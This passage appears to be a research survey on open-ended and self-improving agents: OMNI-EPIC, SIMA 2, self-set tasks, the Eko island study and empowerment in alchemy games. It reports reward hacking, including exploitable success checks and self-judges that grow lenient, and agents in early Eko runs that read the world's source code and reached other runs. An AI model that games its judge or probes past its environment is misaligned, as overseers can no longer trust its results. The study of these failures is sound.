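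Reusing old policies also seemed to help. Over five runs of 25 tasks, the median success rate was 63.2% when each policy started from an earlier one and 36.8% when it started from scratch, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Faldor and colleagues also counted the tasks that the robot learned and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The count kept rising for as long as their resources allowed. But the measure is close to circular, since a language model had already screened the tasks using much the same question. Fifty people also watched videos of the robot, but they judged whether it had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting. They agreed with the automatic test 72.7% of the time.

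OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task, so its results don't show that the generated worlds make any one agent more capable. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. In its method, a language model also writes environments as code. The method raised an agent's average return by 17% over earlier methods, and the agent had some success on tasks where those methods always failed.

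### Code as the judge of success

A system that can invent any task needs a universal reward function, one that can score any task described in words. Faldor and colleagues first tried a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, but it was not accurate enough at judging snapshots of the robot. They used code instead, because a program can read the exact position of every object in a simulation. Code is much less useful for a task such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant, where success depends on appearance.

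The success test is separate from the reward. For running forwards, the robot might receive a reward for speed at every step, while the test only checks whether it has passed a certain point. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit it. But if a language model makes a mistake about the task when it writes the code, that mistake can affect both the reward and the test.

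One of the published programs from the long run has this problem. Its description asks the robot to clean up a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and placing them in the right bins, but the robot cannot pick anything up. The code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it touches the correct bin, which is a solid block. The robot could therefore pass by learning to push the debris against the sides of the bins and return to its starting place, which is not the task described.

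### How SIMA 2 learns from its own attempts

SIMA 2 plays games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it by training a small Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing games and then on tasks with automatic checks. Commercial games seldom let a program read the positions of their objects, so code like OMNI-EPIC's would be of limited use for scoring new tasks.

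To learn an unfamiliar game, the agent works with two other Gemini models, a task setter and a reward model. The task setter gives the agent an instruction it can probably carry out from its current situation. The reward model then scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. Its prompt covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted this prompt on a small set of videos until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

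The task setter can also use the scores to choose what the agent should practise. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the agent at first struggled with an unfamiliar crafting menu, so the task setter focused on that skill until the agent learned it.

Gemini could set and score tasks that it could not perform. Without training on gameplay, the small model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The SIMA Team concluded that acting in a three-dimensional world requires specific training. That conclusion fits the models of 2025 but may not hold for later ones. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 can control robots through low-level commands with their weights fixed, though it's unclear whether the models' training included robot data.

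### Tests in new games and generated worlds

The SIMA Team first tested SIMA 2, before any self-improvement, in ASKA and Minecraft, two games absent from its training. In both, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 managed two. The tasks were also hard for people new to the games, who succeeded at their first attempt on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks.

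Three further tests measured self-improvement. One used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, another used the full loop in ASKA, and the third used worlds from Genie 3, a neural network that generates an interactive world from a text description.

| Test | Practice | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA | The same list throughout | Gemini's scores | Tasks scoring at least 50 rose from under a quarter to all of them |
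| Progress in ASKA | Tasks set by Gemini | How far the agent advanced in one hour with a person giving instructions | It built a shelter, getting much further than before |
| Genie 3 | Mostly navigation in urban scenes | Gemini's scores in urban and natural scenes | Gains on nearly all urban tasks, often of 25 points or more, and on most natural ones |

The fixed-task result is weaker than it looks because the SIMA Team used the same Gemini reward model to train the agent and to measure its improvement. If Gemini consistently overrated some kind of failure, the agent could improve its score by failing in that way. The agent's average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players, but this comparison also relied on Gemini's scores.

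The shelter is better evidence because building it required real progress in the game. But a person chose the instructions in that test, so it measured how well the agent could carry out tasks, not how well the system chose them.

The Genie 3 test shows that the gains extended to scenes the agent had not practised in. After practising in city scenes, it became better at finding things such as a red mushroom in a natural setting. But a generated world adds another possible source of error, since the agent may learn to rely on something that would not happen in a real one. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes methods that use the agent's attempts to improve the generated world as well as the agent, because errors in that world make the training less reliable.

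### Skills that remain without the judge

Voyager's critic also judges attempts, but its judgments don't change GPT-4's weights. SIMA 2's scores do change the agent's weights, so the agent could still use ASKA's crafting menu if Google DeepMind switched off the task setter and the reward model. OMNI-EPIC's policies would also keep working without Claude or GPT-4o.

This difference affects what an agent can learn. *AdaRSI* (2026) points out that improving the tools and procedures around a fixed controller helps a system better use the abilities the controller already has. Voyager's programs combine ready-made commands such as mineBlock, so adding more programs would not teach GPT-4 to aim with a mouse. SIMA 2's training can improve that kind of control directly.

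Changing the weights can also damage other abilities, a risk Voyager avoids by storing skills in a library instead. After its main training, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics competition and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions, in relative terms. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and they came before any self-improvement.

Removing the task setter would, however, end SIMA 2's search for new skills. The agent is trained to carry out instructions, while the instruction to find new skills is in another model's prompt, much as in Voyager. Dong and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also improve the process by which they improve, and they find few examples. SIMA 2's loop does not meet this standard because only the agent learns from it.

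### When attempts become more convincing but no better

A proposer and a judge built from similar models may make the same mistakes, and training can exploit them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. The model was then trained to produce more of the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, measured with a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge did not become more lenient.

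The size of the possible error depends on how often the agent fails. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

so the gap can never exceed 1 − a. With an accuracy of 20%, the limit is 80 percentage points, and the measured gap was about 74. When the model could reason step by step, it started with an accuracy of 84%, and training produced a gap of only 9 points.

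SIMA 2 began its fixed ASKA tasks in the riskier position, since it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them even by Gemini's scores. Those scores were not necessarily inflated in the same way, because seeing whether a campfire has gone out may be easier than spotting an arithmetic error. But the fixed-task test could not have revealed such inflation.

Judges from other model families, Llama and Gemma, also accepted more wrong answers after the Qwen model's training. Even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Having GPT-4o check Claude's proposals, as OMNI-EPIC does, may therefore offer only limited protection against mistakes the two models share.

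When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72%. Making it commit first throughout training prevented the inflation altogether. OMNI-EPIC's success tests have a similar advantage, because a language model writes them before the robot attempts the task. The robot may still exploit a bad test, but a failed attempt that looks successful cannot change the test.

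### Tasks that come with their own tests

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Yifei Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to agents that use software tools. One language model, Llama-3.1-8B, both set the tasks and attempted them. To set a task, it first explored the available tools, such as a shop's database of orders. It then wrote an instruction, a program to check the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system kept a task only if the solution passed the check and none of the three failures did, which left 5.2% of the tasks.

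After training on 800 of these tasks, the model's average success rate on four existing sets of test tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Success at web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, but success at airline customer service rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. With a competing method, in which the same model proposed tasks without exploring first and judged its own attempts, the average reached only 12.9%. The tests had their own checks, so these scores did not depend on the model's judgment of its own attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge, because the methods also differed in how they created tasks.

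One of the researchers checked by hand 50 attempts for each of several versions of the method. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also caused more failed attempts to be counted as successes. This filter keeps tasks whose example solutions pass the success check, so it tends to keep lenient checks, which are easier to pass. Some checks passed an agent that had done nothing. Adding the failure examples removed all the false successes from the sample.

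Some valid attempts still failed because the instructions were incomplete. For example, a customer might ask to return one of their latest orders without saying which one. Zhou and colleagues left that problem open because running the code cannot reveal when an instruction omits information the agent needs.

The number of different tasks also mattered. With only 200 tasks, collecting more attempts at each one improved performance on the practice tasks but slightly lowered it on the calculation tests. With 800 tasks, more attempts steadily improved both. Systems that write their own tasks can therefore gain from variety as well as extra practice, if the tasks and their checks are good enough.

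### Training the model that sets the tasks

In OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2, the task setter follows a prompt and does not improve. Other systems also train the task setter. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the general method, in which a challenger and a solver start as copies of the same language model and reinforcement learning updates both.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the challenger gets more reward for tasks on which the solver does badly. Training on this reward builds the pressure to find new challenges into the challenger's weights. The reward resembles the surprise reward in the playroom of Barto and colleagues, because it falls as the solver masters a task. But it never falls for an impossible task, so the method discourages meaningless tasks by penalizing the model for moving too far from the original language model.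 *Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates admitting tasks to the training pool from rewarding the models.

Difficulty is also an incomplete guide to what is worth learning, since two tasks with the same success rate can teach different skills. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead gives the challenger a higher reward when training on its task would move the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a fixed set of reference problems. People choose the reference problems, so they determine what kind of progress earns a reward.

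Formal verification is a stricter way to keep mistakes out of the reward. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model on programming problems it sets itself, and accepts a solution only if a verifier can prove that the program meets its specification. This prevents the solver from earning a reward for an answer that merely looks right. But the method works only for tasks that a person or model can specify formally, which excludes much of what SIMA 2 practises.

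Where no such proof is possible, the judge can also learn. *RLAnything* (2026) trains the reward model together with the agent and uses feedback from both to adjust the difficulty of the environment. This improved results on computer use, text-based household tasks and coding. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) uses one language model as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and measures progress with a stronger model outside the loop. The outside model provides a better test than the system's own verdict, but Chenyu Zhou's results suggest that even an outside judge should form its own answer before comparing the attempts.

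## Eko: what a coding agent does when given a world and no task

In OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2, language models set the tasks and help decide whether an attempt has succeeded. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) left out both steps. They put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, without a task, a reward or a list of things to try. The agent, called Eko, climbed hills, built towers, made up sports and took notes, and the notes generally improved its performance on tasks it had not known were coming. Since neither a formula nor a task setter directed Eko, the experiment helps show how much of an agent's search for new skills can come from the language model itself.

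### A body, an island and some text files

The assistant was Claude Code, a program in which one of Anthropic's Claude models writes and runs code. The main experiment used thirteen copies running Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on an island with raised platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko read a list of every object's name, position and shape instead of receiving images, and it acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The designers also included a hidden rule that makes new cubes appear when the rock hits something with enough force.

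A control program started each session with the word "Begin". Language models tend to finish their turn and wait for a reply, so whenever Eko stopped, the program sent "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The program also cleared the conversation and reset the island to its initial state every hour. Cloos and colleagues added these resets because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

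Only Eko's files survived a reset. One was a log of events, another held techniques and facts, and the agent could add its own notes and programs. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agent learned had to be stored in its files, much as Voyager stores its skills in a code library.

Each agent also started with a description of its character in a file called SOUL.md. Eko's file described it as naturally curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning new things. The instructions did not mention games, building or experiments, but the island contained some hints. Wright (2026) reports in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* that the designers deliberately left the highest point just out of reach. Eko could also read the names of the platforms, which included Spire, Peak and Summit.

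In early runs, some agents read the source code that defined the world, or found other runs and interacted with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then cut the agents off from everything except the island.

### Towers, constellations and bowling

The thirteen agents started from identical conditions but spent their time quite differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. The top was too high to jump to, so three stacked a column of cubes against the Spire and five used the rock as a step. Four agents built towers at least ten cubes high.

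Agent 9 tried many different activities. It had recorded as a fact that it could not put the rock down, but in the second hour it tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to climb the Spire. It spent most of the fourth hour spelling its name in cubes. Later it set up the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes arranged as pins. From hour 15 it laid out a different pattern on the ground every hour, including Orion and Cassiopeia.

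Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It spent most of its run arranging the cubes into pictures, such as a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. At the start of each session it checked its list of past pictures and chose something new. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube in the sea. According to Wright, it then built a memorial from four cubes, walked to each compass point in turn and stood in the middle for the rest of the session.

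Some agents also spent time doing nothing on the island. When prompted to continue, they replied with a single full stop, often after describing this as a rest.

Agent 1 ran something close to a controlled experiment. It had earlier thrown a block straight up while standing, and the block reached a height of 19.55. It expected a block thrown during a jump to reach about 26, but that one reached 32.24. The agent guessed that the block had picked up some of its body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should peak lower than one thrown while standing, even though the agent would release it from higher up. The agent wrote down that prediction, threw a block while falling and measured a peak of 16.27.

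The island's code confirms the explanation:

launch velocity = throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × the body's velocity

Six of the thirteen agents discovered this, which surprised the designers. The designers had used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to write the island's code, and Codex had added the last term without being asked.

The agents were less reliable at explaining what they saw. Agent 9 recorded that a block fully inherits the body's velocity, when it inherits about a third. Another conclusion was that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

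### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues argue that these activities have the marks by which scholars recognise play in people and animals. They look for four signs.

| Sign | A source for it | Example on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary rules or obstacles | The philosopher Bernard Suits, who made accepting them part of the definition of playing a game | Agent 1 circled a monument by hopping between the eight cubes around it, without touching the ground |
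| Repetition with variation | The psychologist Gordon Burghardt, who lists it among five criteria for animal play | Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions |
| Make-believe | The sociologist Roger Caillois, who called it mimicry | Agent 10 laid out a clock face and, at 16:00, stood in the place of the hour hand |
| Activity for its own sake | The historian Johan Huizinga, who placed play outside material interest and profit | Agent 10 cancelled its own juggling record |

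The juggling record is Cloos and colleagues' most striking example of autotelic behaviour, in which an agent sets and pursues goals for their own sake. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks and reported fifty cycles without a drop in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. After the first cycle, the program had been catching each block again before it got out of reach. The agent declared the record invalid, added a longer wait and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

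Nothing on the island rewarded this correction, and an agent that cared only about a high number could have kept the fifty. But a coding assistant normally spends much of its work finding out why a program has produced an impossible result, so the correction may come from that habit as much as from a sense of fair play.

Language models did most of the classification. One model read the records of 23 runs and found 682 episodes of play, or about 38 per run for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. An episode needed only one of the four signs, and setting a new goal counted as the first. The catalogue therefore includes agent 1's five-hour effort to climb the Spire, which could equally be called ordinary problem-solving. However, the model's instructions allowed it to report no episodes and excluded anything the agent only talked about.

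All four signs concern behaviour, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether Eko enjoys anything. RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese version of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the views of two outside researchers. Burghardt thought the work met some of his criteria. Eunice Yiu, who studies children's exploration at Berkeley, also wanted evidence about thinking and motivation, because the models might only be following their prompt and imitating people. Nathan Cloos conceded that it could all be role-play but said the play also helped the agents learn.

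That reply shows that the activity was useful, but not why it happened, since someone who only pretends to be curious about an island will still find out what is on it.

### What thirty hours of experience were worth

To test whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the thirteen a fresh island, a specific goal and one hour. They compared these agents with thirteen new ones that had the same model and instructions but empty memory files.

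| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

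The first goal depends on the hidden mechanism. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building a third requires making more cubes by throwing the rock. Almost all of the experienced agents had discovered this during their thirty hours, but a new agent could also discover it within the hour. One new agent built two towers, reported that it had reached the maximum, went exploring, and noticed an extra cube near the rock. It ended up with five towers. Part of the experienced agents' advantage was therefore the time they saved by already knowing the mechanism.

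Experience made no clear difference to the height of each agent's tallest tower, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn how to stack. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than every new agent's tallest.

The results are good evidence that time on the island produced useful knowledge. They are weaker evidence about the effect of play in particular, because the experiment had no group that spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks or acting at random. Such a group might have learned as much about the rock, or more.

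Eko's notes helped, unlike the self-written ones in SkillsBench. This is probably because Eko's notes recorded things the model did not already know, which would fit Guo and colleagues' explanation. Opus 4.7 could not have known from its training how rocks behave on this island.

### Deleting a technique and deleting a mistake

Everything Eko learns is in readable text, so an experimenter can remove one piece of knowledge without changing the rest. Cloos and colleagues did this with three agents, erasing every mention of a chosen belief from both memory files. They then gave the edited and unedited versions five one-hour attempts at each of the four goals.

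Agent 2 lost the rock technique. Its average fell from six towers to two, the most the original cubes allow, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. The loss was therefore specific to the technique in the deleted text.

Agent 1 lost the mid-jump throwing technique, and the time it took to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. Yet it got more objects onto the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. Evidently, a true and useful note can hold an agent back if it leads the agent to use one technique where another would work better.

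Agent 7 had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers without the note, so deleting the mistake restored an ability that the note had impaired.

These tests show that written notes can carry a skill, but they cover only three hand-picked agents. Repeating each test five times makes the result for that agent more certain, but it doesn't show how often other agents would produce the same result.

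Agent 12 labelled as "verified" its claim that a jump lifts the body by only about 2 centimetres, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. The claim was wrong, since other agents repeatedly jumped onto the platforms. Because agent 12 followed its own advice, it avoided the attempts that would have corrected the mistake, and it never climbed a platform in the later tests either. Agent 9 had been just as wrong about the rock, but discovered its mistake when it tried again.

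Eko has no equivalent of Voyager's critic and decides for itself what counts as verified. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written. Cloos and colleagues suggest that letting agents share their notes might help, because different agents tended to make different mistakes.

### Removing the curiosity file

An agent that reads a description of itself as curious and easily bored might explore just to match that description. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Opus 4.7 agents for thirty hours without SOUL.md. They also shortened their own addition to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), leaving only the location of the agent's files, the fact that the files persist, and how to look up the commands. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

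Eko's exploring, building and games continued after the sentences about curiosity were removed from its prompt. This is the most direct evidence that the tendency does not depend on being told to be curious. It also distinguishes Eko from Voyager, whose prompt asks for new and diverse things.

However, the agents still received a message to continue doing whatever they wanted, which gave them more turns without suggesting how to use them. RFID世界网 notes that Eko often stood still until this message arrived, so Eko's persistence came partly from the control program.

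The templates for the memory files also stayed. They instructed the agent to record techniques and knowledge, label untested ideas as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute them. These instructions gave the agent a reason to run experiments and collect skills. They are less likely to explain the bowling and the constellations, which the templates did not mention.

The comparison was also fairly coarse. Cloos and colleagues drew up a fixed list of activities after watching recordings of Eko, and a language model then read each agent's memory files and marked which of these activities the agent had recorded. An agent that bowls once therefore counts the same as one that bowls for ten hours. The play ratings and competence tests did not include these five agents, so removing the file might have made them less playful, or worse at learning, without changing which activities they tried.

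### The same prompt with other models

Cloos and colleagues also changed the model while keeping SOUL.md and the full prompt. Five agents used GPT-5.5 with Codex, and five used Kimi K2.6 with Kimi Code. Both groups took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

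The description of a curious character does not seem to have been enough to make these agents behave like Claude, though the coding software also changed and may explain part of the difference. Similar differences appeared among the Claude models, perhaps because a more capable model finds more to do in the same place. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play. The scores add up over episodes, so they reflect how much an agent played as well as how clearly. Three Opus agents discovered the mid-jump throw in that time, while none of the thirteen Haiku 4.5 agents or the thirteen Sonnet 4.5 agents did.

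An earlier experiment without a simulated world, body or objects also found large differences between models. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. The models could store memories and message an operator. In three runs each, GPT-5 and o3 always started projects, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 always examined its own nature. The other three models varied from run to run.

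Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so these runs also included a suggestion about what to do. But all six models received the same prompt, so it cannot explain the differences between them. The surroundings probably matter too. Opus 4.1 had only text to work with and wrote about itself, while Opus 4.7 had cubes and built things.

The variety of Eko's activities is better evidence of curiosity than the fact that it kept busy. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through household, science and shopping tasks. Some agents continued, sometimes even after acknowledging that the task was missing. They could still see their earlier actions, which often hinted at what to do next. Eko had no such history when it first arrived on the island, so a habit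 of carrying on can explain some of its activity but not which activities it chose.

Together, the comparisons suggest that the model matters more than SOUL.md, but they do not show how Opus 4.7 acquired the tendency. In *MIT Technology Review reports AI agents invented games, drawings when left alone* (2026), Antonio Norelli describes the missing piece as a machine that can learn "without an external intelligent entity providing demonstration or rewards". This fairly describes the thirty hours on the island, but not the model's training, in which it had already learned from human writing what basketball is and that people build memorials.

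### An agent told to invent its own tasks

A year earlier, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a similar agent with much less success. Their agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and worked in a folder where it could list, read and write files and run code. Unlike Eko, it was prompted in a separate step of each run to propose a task. It then carried out the task and saved a summary for later runs. It was also encouraged in the prompt to be curious and explore.

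The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect squares, all exercises common in training data. It explored the folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task and proposed the same one again in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers had it save each one along with its actions and the outcome.

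Asking for new tasks was therefore not enough to produce variety, while Eko produced it without being asked for tasks. This does not show that the request did harm, because the model, surroundings and memory system also differed. Qwen3-4B is far weaker than Opus 4.7, and a folder of files offers less to discover than an island with its own physics. Nachkov and colleagues also described their agent's behaviour without measuring it, so there are no scores to compare with Eko's.

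Their explanation is that the model had probably never been trained to generate tasks, and they propose training models directly to explore and to choose goals that build on one another. Cloos and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could strengthen a model's tendency to play by drawing on research into curiosity and intrinsic rewards. This would bring formulas such as learning progress back into the training of the language model itself.

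## Empowerment measured in people and in language-model agents

Cloos and colleagues had a language model read Eko's records and count episodes of play. Empowerment is a more formal way to describe behaviour. Researchers can calculate it from a record of what an agent did and what happened next, even if nobody trained the agent to maximise it. They have tried this with people and language models playing an alchemy game, people and trained agents in Crafter, and language-model agents on simulated websites. Players who got further usually had more empowerment or favoured it more strongly in their choices. But the researchers calculated different quantities under the same name, and a player can score highly on any of them without caring about control.

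### What people combine in an alchemy game

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game in which players combine elements two at a time to make new ones. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and can make 720 elements, including glass, cookie dough and Frankenstein's monster. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce an element.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the records of 29,493 unpaid online players. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements, and nine players found all 720.

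Brändle and colleagues tested two explanations of how people chose. The first was uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had seldom used. If a player has made T attempts and t of them involved a given element, its uncertainty value is

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used has a value of 2.15, and one used nine times has a value of 0.68.

The second was empowerment, which they defined as the number of different elements that a new element can produce. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements. Combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. A player who wants more options should therefore combine life with clay.

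Players cannot see the recipes, so Brändle and colleagues needed an estimate of what a person might expect from each pair. They trained one neural network to predict whether a pair would work and another to predict what it would make, using embeddings of the elements' names. They used each network's predictions only for pairs it had not trained on. The value of a pair is then

E(pair) = P(it works) × Σ P(it makes i) × E(i)

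where the sum runs over every element i. If a pair has a 50% chance of working, and would then make a human or an alien with equal probability, its value is 0.5 × (0.5 × 83 + 0.5 × 1) = 21.

Finally, they compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the same player could have chosen, and fitted a regression to find which differences predicted the choice. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22. Players also strongly tended to reuse the elements they had just used, partly because elements stay on the screen after a failed combination, but allowing for this habit did not reduce the weight on empowerment.

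Two other patterns supported the same conclusion. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others. They were also more likely to keep playing after making such elements, whereas recent success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

Much of this could come from players simply wanting combinations to work, since a pair that makes nothing offers no empowerment. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared each successful choice with a random successful pair, and each failed choice with a random failed one. Empowerment still predicted people's choices, but its weight was only 0.08. That analysis used the game's real recipes instead of the networks' predictions, so this weight is not strictly comparable with the headline figure. In a second check, they added the predicted chance of success to the regression, and empowerment had a weight of 0.12.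 People probably do look beyond the next success, but less than the headline figure suggests.

### Removing the meaning

Brändle and colleagues then built two versions of a smaller alchemy game with identical recipes. Tiny Alchemy had ordinary names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Nank" and "Phrime". About a hundred people played each version, earning ten cents for each new element.

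| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Weight on empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

People no longer preferred empowerment when they could not guess what an element might lead to. They may want control but need to understand the world to find it, or they may simply like combinations that make sense.

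On either reading, the result is relevant to the choice between a formula and a language model. DIAYN's formula doesn't use the meaning of anything, whereas people playing Tiny Alchemy seem to have pursued something like empowerment by using their knowledge of the world. GPT-4 supplied this kind of knowledge in Voyager. Language models also encode what clay and humans are, so in principle they could do the same as the people did.

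### Language models play the same game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four language models play Little Alchemy 2 in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*. At each turn, the model received the rules, the elements it had made and its earlier attempts, and replied with two elements to combine. Each game lasted 500 attempts.

| Player | Average number of elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
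| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human average comes from Brändle and colleagues' online players, 90% of whom stopped before 500 attempts. Because most of them made fewer attempts than the models, GPT-4o did worse than the table suggests, and o1's lead is less dramatic than it looks. The paid players of Tiny Alchemy, who made almost as many attempts as the models, found 89 elements, half of o1's total, in a game with fewer to find.

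o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The other three models in the table replied without that training. When Pan and colleagues tried another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, it reached roughly the human level.

The regression weights were similarly split. The two Llama models and GPT-4o put almost no weight on empowerment, while o1 put more weight on it than people did. Pan and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Higher temperatures made the models rely more on uncertainty but had no detectable effect on their use of empowerment. The models repeated pairs less often, but most of the new pairs they tried made nothing.

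Adding advice to the prompt did not significantly improve GPT-4o's performance either. When Pan and colleagues told it to check its past attempts, reason step by step and consider which elements might open up more possibilities, it found 43 elements on average.

### Did the models already know the recipes?

Little Alchemy 2 came out in 2017, and players had downloaded it more than ten million times by 2021. Recipes for such a popular game are easy to find online, so models' training data may include many of them. Pan and colleagues' comparison does not show whether models recall the recipes or work out which items are likely to combine.

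The difference affects the regression as well as the scores. A model that had memorized recipes would choose pairs that work, and such pairs have higher predicted empowerment than pairs that fail. The regression would therefore give empowerment a positive weight even if the model's choices did not depend on what an element might lead to. Brändle and colleagues' controls for success deal with this problem in people, and o1's results would need the same controls.

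Pan and colleagues also adjusted the empowerment values during play, raising an element's value after it helped make something new and lowering it slightly after a failure. The weight may therefore partly reflect a habit of reusing elements that have worked before.

Memory of the recipes alone is unlikely to explain the models' results. Brändle and colleagues' simulated player, which had a complete list of recipes, made something new on almost every attempt, while o1 did so on only about a third. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in one turn also looks more like guesswork than recall. It considered combining a city with water to make a port or a harbour, wrote that it did not know whether the game included this, and tried it without success. A game like Tiny Pixels would rule out recall but also remove the clues that people need. A better test would keep the familiar names and change the recipes.

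### Reading Llama's layers

Pan and colleagues also looked inside the larger Llama model to find out why it neglected empowerment. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers (80 in this model), which transform the numbers. At every layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites these numbers as features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched for the feature that best matched each quantity.

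A feature in layer 2 correlated with uncertainty at 0.73. The feature that best matched empowerment had a correlation of 0.55 and did not appear until layer 72. The feature that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues concluded that such models think "too fast", choosing a pair before they have computed what it might lead to.

The order of the layers is weak evidence for that conclusion. An element's uncertainty depends only on how often it appears in the list of past attempts, so it can be computed in early layers. Empowerment takes more processing because it depends on what the element means and what people make with it. A layer 1 feature that counts past uses could also predict the choice even if the choice isn't made in that layer.

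When Pan and colleagues switched off the empowerment feature in layer 72, near the end of the network, the model's already small weight on empowerment fell further. This suggests that the later layers still affect the model's choice and that the first layers do not fix it completely. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's replies invalid, so that feature seems to do something more basic than guide exploration. Strengthening the features did not improve the model's play.

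The contrast with reasoning models is better evidence that time to think matters. A model that writes out its reasoning can work out what an element might lead to and use that when it chooses. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison in which GPT-4o's reasoning was shorter and less detailed than DeepSeek-R1's. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra thinking.

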